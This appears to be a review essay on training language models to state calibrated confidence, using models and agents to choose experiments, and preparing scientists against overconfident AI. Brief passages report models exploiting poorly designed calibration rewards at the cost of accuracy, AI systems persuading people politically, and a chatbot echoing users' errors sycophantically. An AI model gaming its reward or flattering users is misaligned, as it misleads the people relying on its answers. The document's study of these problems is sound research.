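A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence now scores 0, while an answer given with 70% confidence that has a 70% chance of being right scores 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right scores p² on average, so it does best by giving its most likely answer and stating the true chance that the answer is right.

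*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a logarithmic penalty, which punishes confident errors much more heavily. It avoided the cheating problem by having the model answer first and then training only its confidence in that answer.

The table shows the results of the two studies. Damani and colleagues compared their model with one trained only to answer correctly, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared theirs with the same model before training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The last column shows how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

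| Study and questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, same type as in training | 63% → 62% | 37 → 3 | 50% → 69% |
| Damani and colleagues, six unfamiliar sets | 54% → 56% | 46 → 21 | 50% → 68% |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, trivia as in training | 63% → 63% | 35 → 2 | 59% → 86% |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, medical exams | 51% → 52% | 45 → 11 | 51% → 66% |
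| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, common sense | 69% → 72% | 28 → 29 | 54% → 64% |

Training for honest confidence barely reduced accuracy. Calibration became nearly perfect on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones the gap between confidence and accuracy was still 11 to 29 points, which is too large for a biologist whose decision depends on whether a figure is above or below 90%. Still, confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones on every question set, including the common-sense questions, where calibration didn't improve.

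The reward improved calibration more than instructions did. When Damani and colleagues only asked the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell from 37 points to 34. Their trained model still sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

These models were far smaller than the leading systems, though *CALIBER* (2026) reports good calibration from a related method in a model about four times as large as the one Damani and colleagues used. The reward's design also matters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploited badly designed rewards and lost accuracy as a result, mainly on harder questions. Researchers are likely to ask such questions, and a developer who checked only average accuracy could miss the loss.

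### Confidence in biological hypotheses

Unlike a trivia question, the biologist's hypothesis has no known answer yet. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) came closer to her situation in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* by hiding the results of experiments that biologists had already done. Their 96,000 training cases included hypotheses such as "drug D increases the activity of gene G in cell line C". A model received up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true.

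Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three-quarters of the time. But their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that, by the squared penalty, they did no better than always answering 50%. Their estimates were too low, the opposite of the error that most worries critics of confident AI. Part of the reason may be that exactly half of the test's hypotheses were true, while a model might reasonably expect most claims about a particular drug and gene to be false. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse.

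Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model on the squared penalty. Its calibration error fell to about 3 points, and its rankings matched or beat those of the larger models. They also used the model's predictions to choose the experiments expected to reveal the most about the hypothesis. Its choices yielded about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as those of the best larger model. None of the larger models had been trained for the task.

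This is unusually direct evidence that better calibration can improve the choice of a next experiment, although a model made the choice, and from a fixed list. Part of the benefit depended on training in the right field. When the researchers trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed at about the right level, but it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true. A biologist working in a field the model wasn't trained on might therefore get well-calibrated estimates that do little to help her choose between the enzyme and DNA damage.

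### Teaching models to look for counterexamples

A well-calibrated model can still run uninformative tests. *Failing to Falsify* had language models play a version of Wason's number game in which they chose their own triples and could run up to 45 tests. Models that more often tried triples that didn't fit their own guess about the rule found the rule more often.

Two prompts borrowed from psychology encouraged this. One told the model to take a property of its last triple and try the opposite, so that after three rising numbers it might try three falling ones. The other used the DAX and MED labels that had helped human players, which gave the model a second rule to work on. Across both prompts, the success rate of six reasoning models rose from 42% to an average of 56%. In five models that answered without reasoning, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt but fell to 13%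 with the second, perhaps because keeping track of two rules was too much for them.

The researchers then trained models on examples of play under the "opposites" prompt, so that they would use the strategy without a reminder. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way also got better at working out which objects switched on a machine, though a prompt written for that task helped it more. It also got better at correcting its own mathematics, solving 60% of a set of competition problems with up to five retries, compared with 33% for the untrained version. A 32-billion-parameter model improved only from 73% to 80%, which could have been chance.

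But this strategy works well in the number game because the game's rules are usually broader than a player's first guess. A model that had learned always to try the opposite would waste most of the biologist's experiments on her library of compounds, where positive tests were the better way to expose a mistake. A model needs to learn which test is most likely to expose a mistake, which is closer to what Igoe and colleagues rewarded.

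### Research agents that record their beliefs

An AI agent that runs a long investigation can lose track of what it believed and why. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) cites Ríos-García and colleagues, who analyzed agents' work and found that agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of cases and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only about a quarter.

Their own system makes an agent keep a permanent record. The agent states each hypothesis with a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It can't call a hypothesis supported until the probability reaches 80%, or refuted until it falls to 20%. The researchers gave an agent based on GPT-5.5 three questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atoms favours, and why. It proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses for each question and eventually settled or shelved them all.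 A similar agent without the record spent 83% of its steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. The comparison was based on step counts, so it doesn't show that keeping a record led to better answers.

Evidence moved some hypotheses from probable to improbable, and others the other way. But every hypothesis that started with a probability above 70% ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested its preferred hypotheses severely enough.

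The first reading has some support, because many of the hypotheses that started with high probabilities were ones the agent had built by refining or merging earlier ones, so they already had evidence behind them. Yet well-calibrated hypotheses at 80% should fail one time in five, and ten independent ones would all survive only about 11% of the time. If the favourites were that good, the agent should have rated them higher. The same agent also chose the tests, judged whether the evidence was sound and set the new probabilities, so it could have repeated one mistake at every step. Researchers could test which reading is right by having a separate agent try to refute only the favourites.

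A record of beliefs covers only hypotheses that the agent has already thought of. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes EpiCompass, a system that also records results that no current hypothesis explains and directions that the agent hasn't tried. EpiCompass proposes four hypotheses at a time, picks one partly because it opens a new direction, and reviews the whole record before submitting an answer.

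Yu and colleagues tested an agent that writes down what remains unexplained, using simulated worlds with hidden laws, including one about the rates of enzyme reactions. With the same number of experiments, it did better than an agent that compared four hypotheses without a record and one that tried to refute its favourite before submitting. In the most favourable setting, it was 21% more accurate on the enzyme task than the best alternative. So writing down what remains unexplained seems to help beyond comparing several hypotheses or trying to refute one, at least when a computer can run the experiments.

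### Warnings

A warning is the simplest way to prepare people for confident answers. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate and can present only one side of an issue. Participants then talked to an AI instructed to change their political views. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) and didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI.

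The researchers measured views immediately after the conversation, so they can't say whether people would remember the warning a week later. Every AI in the study was also trying to persuade, so any resistance counted as a success. The study didn't test whether people could resist wrong answers and still accept right ones, as a scientist needs to do.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, gave people a task with right answers: classifying images of invented tissue samples with help from a simulated AI that always erred in the same direction. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made them less likely to follow its errors than telling them that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about AI errors and bias also helped, but warned participants who used the AI still made more mistakes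 than people who worked without it.

Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. Some had picked up its bias and kept making the same kind of error, though warnings reduced this too. Similarly, a biologist who has stopped using the LLM might still look for enzymes first.

### Practice and courses

Practice with wrong AI advice could teach people to be careful, but only if they find out the advice was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that argued for the right answer, the wrong one or a mixture. After each of five conversations, some participants learned the correct answer. These participants later followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Those who didn't learn the answers followed the unreliable AI more often (48%)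 than the reliable one (38%).

The biologist usually works without such feedback, so a year of using an LLM may not teach her when to doubt it. A laboratory could offer better practice by asking the model about projects the lab has already finished, including the failures, and showing newcomers what the experiments found. Jones and colleagues tested reliance over only five conversations, so it isn't clear how long the caution would last.

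Courses on using AI have had mixed results. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios and discussed their rankings with GPT-4o. Everyone saw a short video about sycophancy. Some then learned specific defences, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking the AI for criticism, while the rest learned general prompting skills. After the specific training, the AI was less likely to place an item in the same wrong position as the participant had. It still repeated participants' errors about as often overall, and the participants' final rankings were no more accurate. The researchers didn't follow up with participants later.

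Other courses made people feel better informed about AI. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people play the part of a model in training. They reported higher AI literacy than a control group, but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. An interactive tutorial in *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy from 3.56 to 3.77. Such ratings don't measure whether people catch more errors. The physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice was flawed.

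The best evidence that the effects of training can last comes from exercises designed before scientists used LLMs widely. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 studies that checked for an effect at least two weeks after training. Most used video games that put players in situations likely to trigger a bias and then gave them feedback. In several studies, players still showed less confirmation bias after eight weeks, and one study found reductions in other biases after twelve. Training videos generally worked less well.

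Nearly all of these studies tested people with questions like those in the training. Only one tested whether people behaved differently in a realistic situation outside the training, and it found some signs that they did. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to expect much improvement in real decisions.

### Working with several hypotheses

Scientists have had advice on this problem for more than a century. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin compared a researcher's feeling for a favourite explanation to a parent's affection for a child. He advised researchers to list every reasonable explanation before investigating, work out what each implies and give each a fair share of attention.

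The biophysicist John Platt turned this into a stricter procedure in *Strong Inference* (1964):

1. Write down rival hypotheses.
2. Design an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them.
3. Carry it out well enough to get a clear result.
4. Divide the surviving hypothesis into more specific ones and start again.

Even if a second compound that blocks the enzyme also stops the cells from dividing, the biologist's original compound could still work by damaging DNA. Under Platt's method, she would give the original compound to cells with a version of the enzyme that the compound can't bind. If those cells stop dividing, the enzyme isn't needed to explain the effect, and if they keep dividing, DNA damage alone can't explain it.

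Chamberlin thought that several causes often act together. If the compound both blocks the enzyme and damages DNA, the altered cells will still stop dividing, and the biologist might wrongly rule out the enzyme. She would need to ask how much each cause contributes.

Both essays argue from experience and example. Platt credited strong inference for rapid progress in molecular biology and high-energy physics, but those fields may have progressed quickly because they had questions that a single experiment could settle. A proper test would be to assign some laboratories to use the method and compare their findings with those of other laboratories.

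The experiments with number games and AI agents test only parts of this procedure. Human players and reasoning models did better when they had a second rule to investigate, but that rule was "everything the first one excludes", which is easier to think of than a rival explanation such as DNA damage. The results for *EpiCompass* suggest that a list of rivals helps more when the researcher keeps adding to it. These results are reasons to try the procedure. Writing a list takes little time, though testing every rival on it could be expensive.

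### Would better calibration lead to more deference?

If training succeeds, researchers may check the model's answers less because they have good reason to trust it. Whether that happens depends on how they treat the model now.

Take 100 of the biologist's hypotheses, of which 75 are right. As before, a test costs 10 and acting on a wrong hypothesis costs 100. The overconfident model gives each hypothesis a 95% chance of being right. A better model gives 60 of them a 95% chance and the other 40 a 45% chance, and both figures are accurate.

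| What the biologist does | Tests | Wrong hypotheses she acts on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the overconfident model | 0 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Ignores it and tests everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Uses the better model | 40 | 3 | 700 |

The better model leads a trusting biologist to test more and a wary one to test less, and both are better off. So the objection is right that deference could become more common among careful researchers, but this would usually improve their own projects.

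If a laboratory skips testing sixty hypotheses because a model is 95% confident in each, other laboratories never get those sixty results. About three of the hypotheses will be wrong even if the model is well calibrated, and if many laboratories use the same model, they may all act on the same three. It also becomes hard to tell whether the model is still calibrated. In a new version, answers given with 95% confidence could be right only 75% of the time, and nobody would notice if researchers had stopped testing them.

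Random checks could limit the damage. If the biologist tests 6 of the 60 high-confidence hypotheses, she spends 60 and avoids an expected loss of 30, for a net cost of 30. Six tests are too few to show much about whether the 95% is accurate, but 20 laboratories doing the same would have 120 results, with about 6 failures expected if it is accurate and about 30 if the true rate is 75%. No single laboratory has much reason to pay for this, so it is a natural job for funders.

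### Funding and publishing

Money can increase replication where researchers already want to do it. The Dutch replication programme received far more proposals than it could fund, but that doesn't show that funding would persuade researchers who see no need to replicate.

Journals can also make it safer to test a hypothesis that might fail. For a *registered report*, a journal reviews the question and methods before researchers collect data, and agrees to publish whatever they find. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

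The format may not explain the whole gap, because many of the registered reports were replications and researchers may choose the format for ideas they doubt. But a literature with more failed predictions would give future models more examples of effects that turned out not to exist. If Bao and colleagues are right that models rarely propose null hypotheses because they rarely read about them, those examples could help in a way that a calibration reward can't.
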